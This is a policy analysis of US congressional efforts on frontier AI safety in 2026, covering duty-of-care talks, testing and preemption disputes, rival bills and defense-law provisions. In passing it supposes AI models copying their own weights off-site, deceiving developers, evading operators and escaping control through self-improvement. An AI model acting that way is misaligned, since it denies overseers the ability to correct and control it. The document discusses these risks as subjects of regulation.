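The duty of care depends almost entirely on what "reasonable" means, and Reuters could not find out what would qualify. Suppose two developers discover that their models can help someone make a dangerous virus. One installs a filter that stops 95% of harmful requests in tests. The other installs a stricter filter that stops 99% but also refuses some legitimate questions from doctors. If the standard is common industry practice, the first filter may be good enough, and companies will in effect set the standard themselves. If the Commerce Department can set a minimum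 of 98%, the first company has to do more. If the law leaves the question to judges, the companies may not know whether their filters are good enough until after a lawsuit.

Gold and Wu (2026) report in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups thought the negotiations risked letting the industry police itself, while OpenAI was the most supportive company. Critics were worried about the version in which companies wrote their own standard. Anthropic wanted stronger disclosure duties than the draft contained, and it did not want the Commerce Department to have an open-ended power to stop it.

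Some Republicans thought the industry should act before Congress did. Thom Tillis of North Carolina disagreed with Trump's description of the danger as a hoax, but he wanted companies to work out how to regulate themselves and what consequences they should face for breaking the rules. Congress could then write some of those rules into law. Cantwell wanted strong federal standards, independent testing and "real safeguards". A duty of care could have accommodated either view, depending on who defined it. This may explain why it attracted negotiators but also why they could not finish it.

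#### Blocking a release

The senators also disagreed about what should happen if the government thought a model was too dangerous to release. Reuters reported on September 11 that they were debating a role for federal courts, where a company could challenge a government decision. They had not settled how much power the government would have.

If officials must persuade a judge before they can stop a release, the company can keep selling the model during the case, and the danger may pass or come true before the judge rules. If officials can act first, the company loses sales until it wins, which was Anthropic's position in June. The FRONTIER Act also lets the Commerce Secretary act first, though with deadlines and a hearing.

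#### The price for the states

The part of the measure that involved the courts would also have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks, according to Rozen. A senator who wanted a federal power to block dangerous models would therefore have had to accept preemption too. Cantwell opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak, and nobody could judge the standard's strength while "reasonable" was undefined.

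State legislators had started to prepare for this argument. On September 3, the lead sponsors of frontier AI laws already passed in the states called the summer's incidents a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026). The senators were asking states to give up some of their authority for a bill whose text had not been made public.

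#### Which dangers counted

According to Gold, Cruz posted on X that he was working on legislation about "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". The draft may have been broader, but his description, read literally, left out hacking and loss of control, the two dangers that the July incident had involved and that Amodei was warning about. It was even narrower than the 2024 framework from Mitt Romney's group, which also covered chemical and cyber threats.

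Klobuchar spoke more generally of "the greatest risks posed by AI models" and wanted developers to work with government experts to test them. Officials could examine a model for signs that it would evade its operators under her description, while Cruz's might limit them to testing whether it could help with a weapon. A broader list of dangers would have strengthened the federal duty but also displaced more state laws, since which laws the bill displaced would depend on its scope.

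### The rivals

Without waiting for the three senators, two other members, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote on their 2025 bill, which would require developers to submit frontier models to the Energy Department for testing. They argued that hacking by swarms of AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger and that industry-led evaluations were not enough, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

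Their bill had three advantages in September: a public text, a sponsor from each party, and no interference with state laws. But it had been sitting in Cruz's committee for almost a year, and Cruz was trying to finish his own bill. Hawley presented their bill as a modest step. He said the administration was already doing some of this informally, and he wanted "a little more process around it" so that the testing would continue.

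On September 16, twenty organizations and five individuals sent the Senate's leaders a letter setting out the least they would accept. ARI (2026) published the text. The signatories wanted:

- mandatory safety standards that the government sets and enforces
- mandatory, independent evaluation of advanced models, including before companies use them internally
- a federal floor that leaves states free to go further.

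The broad list of signatories included Consumer Reports, Common Cause, the Institute for Family Studies, several AI safety groups, Bourgon, and Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act. Public Knowledge also signed, although in July it had endorsed the FRONTIER Act, which would limit state laws. Either the group had become less willing over the summer to trade away state powers, or it considered the FRONTIER Act an acceptable exception.

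Each of the letter's demands conflicted with something others in the debate wanted. Tillis wanted industry to start the process, the White House preferred voluntary commitments, and the Senate draft included preemption. Although the letter did not call for a pause, a license or a ban, its demands, taken as a minimum, probably ruled out the kind of compromise that Cruz and Klobuchar could have reached that month.

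Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, went much further. In an August 10 letter to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, he had accused their companies of losing control of the technology (Sanders, 2026). The day after Coxon resigned, Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. The bill, which he unveiled on September 23, would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026).

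The Sanders bill addresses the danger Hubinger described more directly than the other bills do, but it also depends the most on its definitions. Developers learn much of what a model can do only after training it, so a ban on superintelligence has to specify an earlier sign, such as the amount of computing used or performance on particular tests, at which they must stop. A threshold set too low would prohibit useful systems, and one set too high could let a company build superintelligence before anyone notices. A new department could adjust the threshold over time, but Congress would first have to create the department, and few Republicans were likely to support that.

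Ro Khanna, a California Democrat in the House, published a five-step plan with some of the same aims. He wanted the government to certify new models, companies to face liability and criminal penalties, and a new federal agency to oversee them. The plan resembles the licensing proposal that Blumenthal and Hawley made in 2023.

Democrats also proposed an AI Safety Board with access to new models for 45 days before release. Cruz blocked that bill. Trump's own officials had considered allowing 90 days in the May version of his executive order. The larger difference is that a statute can require developers to give access, whereas they can decline the June review.

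John Kennedy asked the Senate to pass the narrowest proposal, his kill switch bill, by unanimous consent. The bill would have left the switch under the control of companies rather than the government, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*. Kennedy considered it the only practical bill and thought a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and probably in the lame-duck session too. Rand Paul objected, which stopped the bill.

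| Proposal | Main idea | Position at the end of September |
|---|---|---|
| Cruz–Klobuchar–Thune talks | Duty of care, government testing, some preemption | No public bill |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Energy Department testing before release | In the Senate Commerce Committee since 2025 |
| Sanders bill | Ban on superintelligence; new Cabinet department | Unveiled September 23 |
| AI Safety Board bill | Access to models 45 days before release | Cruz blocked it |
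| Kennedy bill | Kill switch under company control | Paul blocked it |

### The White House accord

President Trump rejected the case for legislation. On September 14, he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He added that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies.

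That last claim is doubtful. The best example of such power was the June order against Anthropic, which had a weak basis in export law. Officials could put great pressure on a company, but no statute let them demand proof of its precautions.

The administration turned to voluntary commitments instead. Johnson said on September 15 that he and Trump were summoning AI leaders to the White House. That month, six developers and chip makers signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, the nonbinding accord on independent audits and internal controls.

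The accord gave opponents of a bill a credible reason to wait. It could produce outside audits within months, while the FRONTIER Act's strictest reviews would not begin for more than a year. Companies could also revise a useless voluntary method more easily than Congress could amend a statute. The accord fits Tillis's preference that companies make rules first and Congress later make some of them binding.

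The accord did nothing, however, about the problem Coxon had raised. He expected companies to cut corners when competition became intense, which is when a promise is easiest to break. The signatories of the September 16 letter had a similar objection to earlier voluntary commitments. They welcomed them but said they would reach only as far as the companies allowed. Hawley's argument for giving informal testing a legal basis also applies to the accord. If the audits are worth having, it makes little sense for them to depend on the willingness of the companies and the president.

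The accord therefore weakened the argument that nobody was doing anything, but left the argument for enforcement largely unchanged. The first effect was probably more important because Congress had little time that month.

### Why alarm in both parties did not produce a bill

The House schedule was another obstacle. The House was about to leave for a six-week recess that would end after the election, and Johnson had signaled that it would not act on AI before then, according to Solender. Even a bill that passed the Senate unanimously in September would have had to wait until November. The two chambers would also have had to combine different texts, because the House had its own frontier AI bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries cited as an example of his party's work.

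Trump was a larger obstacle, because his statements suggested that he would not sign new rules for AI companies. A Republican who voted for the bill would have opposed the president weeks before an election, with little chance of the bill becoming law. Democrats had reason to hesitate because they would have given up state protections in exchange for a federal duty that Trump's Commerce Department would enforce.

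The talks broke down before the negotiators agreed on a text, so neither the House nor the president had anything to reject. More time alone would probably not have produced an agreement, because the negotiators had also failed in July, for similar reasons, when the calendar was less crowded and the subject had less public attention. In July they disagreed over disclosure and the power to stop a company. In September they still had not settled the power to block a release, and the arguments over standards and preemption had become public.

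The senators also feared different things. Cruz spoke about biological and nuclear threats, Hawley and Blumenthal about agents that hack, and Sanders about superintelligence. They could all say that AI was dangerous without agreeing on what developers should have to do. A test of whether a model can help make biological weapons, along with a good filter, can satisfy someone worried about those weapons, but someone worried about superintelligence may consider the same test nearly irrelevant.

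The publicity may even have made a compromise harder. In July, three senators and a few companies were negotiating a limited bill in private. By late September, twenty organizations had published the minimum they would accept, Sanders had proposed a permanent ban, and President Trump had called the danger a hoax. A Democrat who accepted a weak duty of care would have had to defend it against all these critics, and a Republican who accepted a strong one would have had to defend it against Trump.

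The September warning differed most from the July breach in how complete the legislation was at the time. When news of the Hugging Face attack broke, Ted Lieu had a finished bill and only had to introduce it. The three senators had a draft with its hardest questions still open, and neither Coxon's resignation nor the calls from company leaders resolved any of them.

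## October to December 2026: new proposals after the midterm elections

After the Senate talks stalled, the next bill text to become public was a federal draft that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers, which Politico published on October 16. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might even make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it already was. A statute could do this by ruling out the improvised powers that officials used in June and putting little in their place. The midterm elections on November 3 then changed who would decide which drafts got a hearing.

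### What the election changed

Democrats won majorities in both the House and the Senate on November 3 (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). They will choose every committee's chair from January, so Ted Cruz will lose the chairmanship of the Senate Commerce Committee, where the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill has sat since 2025. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, is next in line. She stayed out of the September talks and opposes giving up state laws for a weak federal standard, so a bill like the one Cruz was negotiating would probably have to change before she took it up. In the House, Lori Trahan will be in the majority and Jay Obernolte, her partner on the FRONTIER Act, will be in the minority.

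The new majorities can investigate AI companies, even though they cannot enact a frontier AI bill alone. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects congressional oversight to increase and advises AI companies to prepare for inquiries early in the new Congress. It also advises them to check that any voluntary commitments match what they tell Congress and regulators. Companies may therefore find it harder to break promises that no agency can enforce, because a committee can call an executive to explain the breach under oath.

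In September, Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack for a planned Senate inquiry, LaCasse reported. The same month, more than two dozen AI safety advocates from the left and right asked the administration to publish the details of its voluntary review of new models, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain them. A Democratic committee chair could seek the same information by subpoena.

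### AI in the campaign

Bernie Sanders told CNN that AI had become "a major campaign issue all over the country", according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, had said before the election that AI was often the top issue for voters in his district. Both men wanted Congress to act on AI, so they had a reason to emphasize the issue. But a Quinnipiac poll that Newsweek cites suggests that voters were receptive, as 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI and 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies.

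But voters who worried about AI were not necessarily worried about catastrophe. John Hickenlooper, who had just won reelection in Colorado, mentioned entry-level jobs, energy bills and farmers' water in his November 19 letter before the risk of a catastrophic incident. A member of Congress could address most of these concerns without voting for any frontier AI bill. None of this evidence shows that AI decided a seat.

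Political groups on both sides had large budgets. Leading the Future, which favors light regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. These early sums show how much the industry thought was at stake, but not how much the groups had spent by November or whether the money changed any result.

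Thomas Massie, a departing Kentucky Republican, thought the money would prevent serious regulation. After Dario Amodei of Anthropic promised to campaign for strong guardrails, Massie replied that technology executives write the laws for their own industry and fund the politicians who pass them. "I don't think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it," he wrote. The leaked Anthropic draft partly supports his complaint, but the House proposals after the election were tougher than anything the companies had asked for.

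### The revised FRONTIER Act

Trahan released a revised FRONTIER Act on November 19, less than four months after she and Obernolte introduced the original. She changed the parts that safety groups had criticized most.

| | July bill | November revision |
|---|---|---|
| State laws | Ceiling on three subjects | Federal floor |
| Who picks the outside evaluator | The developer | The government |
| If a developer's precautions are inadequate | The developer describes its response | The government can order it to correct specific faults |
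| Near misses | Not reportable as such | Reportable |
| Head of the federal office | The Commerce Secretary's appointee | An official whom the Senate confirms |

A federal floor matters more now than it would have in July because states have kept legislating. In September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed Senate Bill 813, under which a state agency will designate independent verification organizations to assess the risks of new frontier models, according to LaCasse. A second law sets up a register of AI auditors by 2029. The July bill would have barred California from requiring outside audits of how developers handle catastrophic risk. Under a federal floor, the state could require those audits in addition to the federal ones. Developers would then have to satisfy two sets of evaluators, unless the governments agreed to accept each other's reports.

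Having the government assign evaluators removes their main reason to please the companies they evaluate. But it also weakens the competition that Daniel King had praised, since a developer could no longer avoid a slow or incompetent evaluator, and it gives officials a new way to favor or punish a company. After its disputes with the administration earlier in the year, Anthropic might not want the Commerce Department to choose its evaluator.

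The power to order corrections would close the largest gap in the July bill. If an evaluator found that several hundred employees could copy a model's weights, the developer could reply under the July bill that it planned to review access next year, and the government could not require more unless the danger was imminent. The revision would let officials order the developer to restrict access.

Such an order is also easier to write than the duty of care that senators discussed in September, because officials don't have to define "reasonable steps" for every developer in advance. They do have to know what would fix the problem, which is straightforward for a badly guarded file. If a model deceives its developer, however, there may be no reliable fix to order, and the government would again have to choose between restricting the model and tolerating the risk.

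Reports of near misses could give the government its earliest warnings. If a model tried to copy its own weights to an outside computer and failed only because of a network outage, the developer could argue under the July bill that nothing reportable had happened. Requiring developers to report near misses would remove that argument. It would also have strengthened the case for reporting the odd behavior that OpenAI's staff noticed before the company discovered the attack on Hugging Face. But near misses are hard to define. Nathaniel Moran's June reporting bill covered events that ended safely only through luck or someone else's intervention, so it would exclude cases where a safeguard worked as designed. A looser definition would bring the government many reports of ordinary test failures.

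The last change would require Senate confirmation for the official who runs the system. The July version has the Commerce Secretary appoint that official, a new under secretary. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* attributes this to a drafting quirk. The June draft gave the same powers to the director of CAISI, whom the Secretary would have appointed, and the sponsors apparently kept that method of appointment when they moved the powers to the under secretary. Confirmation would make the official less dependent on the Secretary. It would also let a Democratic Senate reject a nominee who did not believe in the job. But if the two sides could not agree on anyone, the law might take effect with nobody confirmed to run it.

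The revision moves Trahan much closer to the signatories of the September coalition letter that ARI (2026) published, and it nearly meets their demands. However, a power to correct individual faults is narrower than a general safety standard.

It is unclear whether Obernolte supports Trahan's revision. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that in July he wanted uniform national standards. A federal floor would let states set stricter ones. If he does not support the revision, Trahan's bill will be stronger but harder to present as bipartisan. She will need him less for a committee vote in January, when Democrats control the House, but she or a Senate ally will still need Republicans like him to get a bill past the Senate and the president.

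### The SAFE AI Act outline

On the same day, Democrats Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah released an outline of another bill, the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act, or SAFE AI Act. The bill would require frontier developers to provide safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties for violations. The government would have emergency power to stop a model that posed, in Jacobs' words, "a serious and immediate danger".

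Much of this resembles the FRONTIER Act. The main difference for now is that the SAFE AI Act is still a plan for a bill. In Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking expert advice on the text and working with the committees that would handle it. They can still settle the details that caused trouble in the FRONTIER Act, such as what makes a danger "immediate", but nobody can assess their wording yet.

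Maloy said companies should be able to show they had "done their homework" before their systems went into wide use, and that outsiders would check the work. The July FRONTIER Act required regular outside assessments but did not make companies wait for one before releasing a model. If the SAFE AI Act's final text follows Maloy's description, it will be closer to the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which requires developers to cooperate with testing before deployment.

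Maloy's support for a federal floor may be the most useful part of the announcement. Obernolte and Cruz had treated limits on state laws as part of any deal, and after the summer's debates Republicans seemed likely to insist on them. But Maloy praised the outline for leaving room for "Utah and other states" to set their own safeguards. Seventeen Republican governors took a similar view of state power when they opposed the 2025 moratorium. Her support gives Republican senators a conservative reason to vote for a floor, though it does not by itself supply four Republican votes in the Senate.

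### Who should write the bill

Hickenlooper sent his November 19 letter to the two candidates for Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland. He asked for a "day-one plan" on AI and proposed a select committee, a special panel with its own staff, to help the Senate keep up. In September, Senator Ruben Gallego's office had already published his request for a bipartisan select committee that would cover national security, jobs, children, elections and energy. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico had also made a similar call (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*).

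Van Hollen replied by proposing a joint House-Senate committee. He argued that AI affects the work of every standing Senate committee, so a single panel should bring that work together. In the meantime, he would move existing bipartisan bills and strengthen the current committees' oversight. He said the Senate "moves like a glacier" compared with the risks of AI. He also wanted to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical subjects until 1995.

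Schumer's spokesperson answered that the senator had been working for months with the incoming Democratic committee chairs on an AI agenda and would be ready to "hit the ground running" in January. That approach relies on the existing committees, whereas Schumer's 2023 forums bypassed them and produced a roadmap but no bill on frontier models.

The dispute is over whether a new committee could write bills. Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat who supports Van Hollen, wants to copy the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, created in 1946. That committee could send legislation to both chambers, which joint committees almost never can. A panel with the same power over AI would take work away from Cantwell and other chairs just as they gained control of it. Without that power, the panel could hold hearings and publish reports, but any bill would still go through the existing committees.

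House Democrats face the same problem. Foster and Ted Lieu have led a push for a select committee with subpoena power, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, is reportedly open to it. LaCasse noted that Foster and Lieu might struggle to win over Democrats on committees that already oversee AI. House Democrats met similar resistance in 2007, when they created a select committee on global warming. Existing chairs objected, and the new committee could not write legislation. The climate bill the House passed in 2009 came from the Energy and Commerce Committee.

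A new committee would also take time to set up. The House can create one by majority vote, but opponents in the Senate can filibuster a resolution so that it needs 60 votes to advance, and both chambers must agree to a joint committee. Democrats who want a bill early in 2027 would probably do better to start with existing committees and give a select committee the slower job of investigating.

The leadership contest was unsettled in late November. Giella cites an unofficial count of 16 senators for Schumer, six for Van Hollen, three opposed to Schumer but otherwise uncommitted, and about 31 undecided or with unclear positions. The candidates differed more on procedure than on policy. Van Hollen wanted independent evaluations and liability for developers, while Schumer promised comprehensive legislation on risks to security, workers and consumers.

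Van Hollen and Hickenlooper both raised the newer idea of banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors with little human involvement. Hickenlooper would consider a ban, and Van Hollen would prohibit self-improvement that could let AI agents escape human control. Such a ban would address the danger that Anthropic's researchers described in September more directly than most of the bills do. But developers already use AI to write code and run experiments, so a statute would have to specify how much of the work a person must still direct.

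### The new caucus

On November 19, House members also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, led by Beyer, Moran and George Whitesides, a California Democrat. A caucus is a voluntary group of members with no power to approve bills or issue subpoenas. The founders plan to endorse bipartisan legislation, arrange briefings after serious AI incidents and give members outside the relevant committees a way to take part, according to *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (Office of Representative George Whitesides, 2026).

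The caucus's founding members include Obernolte and Trahan, Jacobs and Maloy, and Lieu, so the sponsors of competing bills will have a regular place to meet. This could help them merge their texts or at least agree on definitions. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, notes that seven of the 26 founding members are Republicans, despite the White House's opposition to regulating AI. Counting the three co-chairs, eight of the 29 are Republicans, including three from Utah. These Republicans have agreed to discuss AI safety, which is easier than voting for a bill the president opposes.

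### What could still pass in December

On December 5, Congress had 29 days left before its unfinished bills expired. The SAFE AI Act had not been introduced, and a revised FRONTIER Act would need to pass both chambers. Lieu still hoped to pass his kill switch bill, and Cruz and Klobuchar had put off their own talks until this period. Any AI provision was most likely to pass as part of the annual defense bill, but the AI debate over that bill was about chip exports.

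Because of the election, Republicans who want to limit state AI laws will lose control of the agenda in January, so December is their last chance to write the first draft. Democrats have less reason to accept such limits a few weeks before they take over. A narrow measure that leaves state law unchanged, such as a reporting requirement, would avoid that conflict, but a single senator could still delay it.

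The new Congress will have more time and friendlier committee chairs. Even Chamber of Progress, an industry coalition, has asked it to set AI safety standards, according to *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026). Democrats can hold hearings and bring a bill to the House floor without Republican help, but they cannot make it law without that help while Trump is president. The closer they keep to the federal floor in the November proposals, the more they will depend on Republicans who share Maloy's view.

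## Which provisions have won support from both parties

Most of the main frontier AI proposals since 2023 have had sponsors from both parties, so calling a bill "bipartisan" doesn't help much in judging its chances of passing. Two members, one from each party, are enough to earn the label. Committee approval is harder to get because a majority of the committee must agree on a text. Passage by one chamber and enactment are harder still.

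The table lists these levels separately and distinguishes voluntary measures from mandatory ones. It gives the number of Republican (R), Democratic (D) and independent (I) sponsors for each proposal. "FRONTIER Act" refers to the July version.

| Provision | Main proposals and their sponsors | Furthest stage by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting, voluntary | AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act (1 R, 2 D) | House committee approval |
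| Incident reporting, mandatory | FRONTIER Act (3 R, 3 D); AI Kill Switch Act (1 R, 1 D); AI Incident Reporting Act (1 R) | Sent to committee |
| Published safety plans | FRONTIER Act (3 R, 3 D) | Sent to committee |
| Outside audits | FRONTIER Act (3 R, 3 D) | Sent to committee |
| Government testing, voluntary | AI Security and Innovation Act (5 R, 2 D) | House committee approval |
| Government testing, mandatory | Hawley–Blumenthal bill (1 R, 1 D) | Sent to committee |
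| Whistleblower protection | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (3 R, 3 D at introduction) | Sent to committee |
| Emergency shutdown | AI Kill Switch Act (1 R, 1 D); FRONTIER Act (3 R, 3 D) | Sent to committee |
| Licensing | Blumenthal–Hawley framework (1 R, 1 D); Romney group's framework (2 R, 1 D, 1 I) | Outlines only; the Romney group's later bill lapsed in January 2025 |
| Preemption | 2025 moratorium (Republican leaders); FRONTIER Act (3 R, 3 D) | The moratorium passed the House, and the Senate removed it |

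Only the two voluntary proposals in the table have committee approval. Preemption advanced furthest, but it passed the House inside a tax and spending bill that no Democrat voted for, and the Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Among the broad frontier bills, the FRONTIER Act has the most even split of sponsors between the parties, but no committee has approved it.

### The testing bill that passed committee 29 to 0

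On June 18, 2026, two weeks after releasing the Great American AI Act draft, Jay Obernolte introduced one of its least disputed parts as a separate bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363). The bill would put CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, into law. The center currently exists at the executive branch's discretion, and a future Commerce Secretary could close it.

Three other Republicans and one Democrat, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, initially joined Obernolte in backing the bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Security and Innovation Act*, 2026). The American Institute of Physics later counted five Republican and two Democratic backers in its bill tracker (*AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026*, 2026). The House Science Committee approved the bill 29 to 0 on June 25.

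The center would become the Center for AI Security and Innovation, keeping its initials. Developers could sign voluntary agreements to let it test their models for risks involving hacking or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, using classified methods if necessary. It would also evaluate foreign adversaries' models and compare their abilities with those of American models.

The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the text that the committee took up, contains no compute threshold and no minimum number of deaths. Instead, it would give the center 180 days to publish a definition of the relevant systems based on their characteristics and abilities. That definition could be vague without doing much damage, because the bill explicitly gives the center's director no power to regulate or enforce, and no company would be fined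 for misreading it.

To reassure companies, the bill would also exempt information that a developer gave the center from public-records requests, and bar federal, state and local governments from using it to regulate the related activity. If a developer shared test results showing that its model could help someone design a pathogen, officials would know about the danger but would need evidence from another source before they could write a rule about it. This protection probably makes developers more willing to cooperate, but it also prevents governments from basing regulation on some of the best evidence of danger.

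The committee put off a dispute over funding. The bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 through 2032, although the center's legal basis would expire five years after enactment. Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, the figure in his June draft, but withdrew the amendment. He also withdrew an amendment to lift the cap of 15 on technical experts the center could hire at special pay rates.

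According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the committee's chairman, Texas Republican Brian Babin, supported more money but did not want the amount to endanger the bill's progress. Roll Call puts the center's 2026 appropriation at up to $10 million, while accounts of the June draft put its funding at $15 million. $20 million is a modest increase over either figure for a center that would have to test the most capable models.

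Members added some work on advanced AI by voice vote. An amendment from Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, calls for standards for AI agents, and one from Foushee adds research on how to explain what models are doing. Another, from George Whitesides of California, has the center track AI systems that carry out AI research on their own. By the fall, Anthropic's researchers and several Democratic senators were worrying about that ability.

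Despite the unanimous vote, there was some disagreement. Foushee withdrew an amendment on child safety assessments. Another bill considered that day dealt with data centers' use of energy and water. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, said the majority had threatened to pull it if she offered an amendment on the effects on nearby communities. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, complained in a statement that Republicans had voted down some Democratic priorities and barred others from consideration. She still wanted the House to take up all ten bills before the end of the Congress.

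By mid-September none of them had reached the House floor. Neither had the voluntary flaw-reporting bill (H.R. 9333), which the committee also approved 29 to 0. That bill would direct NIST to work with CISA on common definitions and a national database of AI failures.

### Protection for whistleblowers

Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792; U.S. Senate, 2025) on May 15, 2025, with two other Republicans, Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley, and three Democrats: Chris Coons of Delaware, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz of Hawaii. The bill went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. Obernolte and Ted Lieu lead the House version, H.R. 3460.

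The bill responds to complaints that AI companies have used severance and nondisclosure agreements to silence current and former employees, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Under the bill, employees could take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or a boss. Those who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and receive twice their lost pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*.

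The bill protects people who report violations of federal law, security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology, or failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The danger does not have to involve a crime, so the bill would probably cover a warning about a legal but dangerous training run. The June draft of the Great American AI Act left such warnings unprotected.

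*The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) finds that the bill already meets most of the requirements for strong whistleblower legislation but has two important gaps. The bill might not protect evaluators who test frontier models under contract, or employees who report violations of state AI law. Both groups matter more now than when Grassley wrote the bill, because California, New York and Illinois have frontier AI laws whose violations employees could report, and most proposals for outside audits would put more non-employees in a position to discover a danger.

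Twenty-two groups wrote to the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican, in support of the bill. But in June 2026, more than a year after the referral, Legisletter listed no further action and only one more cosponsor than at the start. Senators as different as Hawley and Schatz support the bill, so party disagreement does not explain the delay well. A committee chair with other priorities can leave a bill like this alone indefinitely without opposing it.

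Obernolte also left whistleblower protection out of the July FRONTIER Act, although he sponsors a bill to create it. One possible reason is that employment provisions could have sent the FRONTIER Act to a third House committee, in addition to the two it already had.

### Biological and nuclear weapons

Two of the earliest AI bills on catastrophic risk would have placed even fewer demands on companies than the CAISI bill would. Ed Markey, the Massachusetts Democrat, and Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, introduced these biosecurity bills in July 2023, the month Dario Amodei testified about the biological danger from AI. One would have had the Department of Health and Human Services assess whether AI could help someone develop dangerous pathogens or biological weapons. The other would have required a public health strategy for dealing with threats from AI. Both bills lapsed at the end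 of that Congress. They show that members of both parties took the biological danger seriously, but only enough to have the government study it.

In 2023, Markey also joined Lieu and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Ken Buck, a Colorado Republican, in proposing that AI should never decide to launch a nuclear weapon. The defense law enacted in December 2024 partly adopted this idea, stating as US policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

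In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a provision closer to Markey's original proposal in its version of the next annual defense bill. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the provision would categorically prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It would not stop the military from using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, had proposed to ban. A president could therefore personally decide to launch a nuclear weapon based on a target list that an AI system had produced.

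The ban is part of a broader set of rules for autonomous weapons. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a system, and the Pentagon would keep a central record of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. The same committee urged the military to use these technologies as much as possible. The administration's budget would cut two-thirds of the funding for the testing office that is supposed to check that the systems work.

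Most of this language came from a bill by two Democrats, Coons and Jack Reed, but the committee's Republican majority added it to its own bill. This is stronger bipartisan support than a single Republican cosponsor would have been, even though the proposal would count as partisan by its sponsors alone.

### What Congress has enacted

Kraus (2026) observes in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that most successful federal AI legislation since ChatGPT's release has passed as part of the annual defense bill. The version enacted in December 2025 included several measures on advanced AI but left out preemption of state AI laws. MeriTalk reported that preemption had drawn "strong bipartisan resistance".

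One provision with support from both parties set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee of senior defense officials to forecast the development of AI, assess what adversaries are doing, and plan for systems as capable as artificial general intelligence. An earlier version of the bill defined that term. The final text does not, but the omission hardly matters because the committee only makes plans.

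Several of the enacted measures deal with security:

- The Pentagon must write a policy on threats to its AI systems, including jailbreaks and poisoned training data, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).
- It must also develop physical and digital security standards for the AI it buys, and Kraus notes that these will become terms of the relevant contracts.
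- The NSA must publish guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by foreign governments. The work falls to its AI Security Center, which Congress had put into law a year earlier, as Axios (2024) reported.

The contract standards come closest to a binding federal safety rule for AI companies, though they apply only to what a company sells to the military. A developer could avoid them by giving up the contract.

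The law also requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems for performance, security and compliance with its own ethical principles. Kraus doubts that the requirement will be applied as cautiously as its wording suggests. In its AI strategy, published after the law passed, the department argues that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", and the strategy created a board to remove barriers to faster adoption. The officials who carry out the assessment will decide how thorough it is.

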